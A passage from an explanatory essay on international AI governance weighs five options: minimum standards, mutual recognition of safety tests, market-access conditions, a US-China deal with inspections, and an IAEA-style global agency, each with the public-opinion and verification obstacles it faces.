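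The country most reluctant to regulate has the most influence over the minimum, because the others need it to sign. If country D in the four-country example agreed only to rules it already followed, the chance of a disaster would stay at 12.7%. Politicians elsewhere might also treat a weak minimum as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

#### Mutual recognition of tests

Countries could accept each other's safety tests, so that a model that passed in one would not have to repeat them in another. The EU and the United States already accept many of each other's inspections of medicine factories. Doing the same for AI would require countries, among other things, to align how they test it and assign responsibility. Guterres argued in Geneva in July that when they do, "safety travels with the technology" (United Nations). The Paris Call's signatories want to make evaluation methods and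 results more comparable, which would also help.

Pew's figures suggest that Americans would accept European tests of AI models more readily than Chinese tests. This may not matter much at first, since most people may not know who tested a model, just as few patients know who inspected the factory that made their pills. But if a model approved abroad caused a disaster, distrust of the foreign regulator could quickly end any agreement to accept its tests. Developers would also have a reason to take their models to the most lenient tester, so countries would still need a common standard.

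#### Conditions on market access

Macron wants to make market access conditional on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants foreign AI models to be sold only if governments can cut them off in an emergency. A country can impose such conditions without waiting for people in other countries to agree, but its own people have to accept that some products may arrive late or not at all.

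Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so it would have little bargaining power on its own. Even a large group of countries can't use market access to control a model that its developer uses only internally or that a foreign military runs. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a country can refuse to import genetically modified seeds before anyone plants them, but a country that refuses to buy an AI model can still suffer a cyberattack carried out with it.

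#### An agreement among frontier states

Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in 2023 that the United States and China should negotiate limits on AI, as the Americans and Soviets had on nuclear weapons. In the two-country example, persuading D to match C's safety standards does more than anything A and B can do, and it requires agreement between only two governments.

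The American and Chinese publics would have to tolerate a deal with a rival. So few Americans trust China to regulate AI that a deal would probably have to depend on inspections, as several Soviet-American treaties did. Guterres objects to leaving other countries out, and said in New Delhi in February that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (UN India, 2026). Other countries would benefit from a deal that worked, but they would have no say over how much risk it allowed.

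Verification may be a bigger obstacle, because AI development is harder to inspect than missiles, which Soviet and American inspectors could count. A satellite can spot a large data centre but can't show what the chips inside are computing, and neither the United States nor China would want to let the other's inspectors look at its most advanced models. Bessent has said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead, and a government that believes this will be reluctant to slow its own developers.

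#### A single global body

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The advisory body he had set up made more modest recommendations in 2024, including a small AI office at the UN. Of all the options, a global agency comes closest to what people chose in Gallego and colleagues' experiment, which was broad membership, UN leadership and some enforcement.

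But the US government rejects global governance of AI despite that support, and an agency without the United States would have no authority over many of the leading developers. Creating an agency could also take too long. Kaan and colleagues warn that scientific advances can make a treaty obsolete before countries finish negotiating and ratifying it, and AI is changing faster than genome editing was when they wrote. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it began work in 1957. The treaty that required most countries to accept its inspections came into force in 1970.
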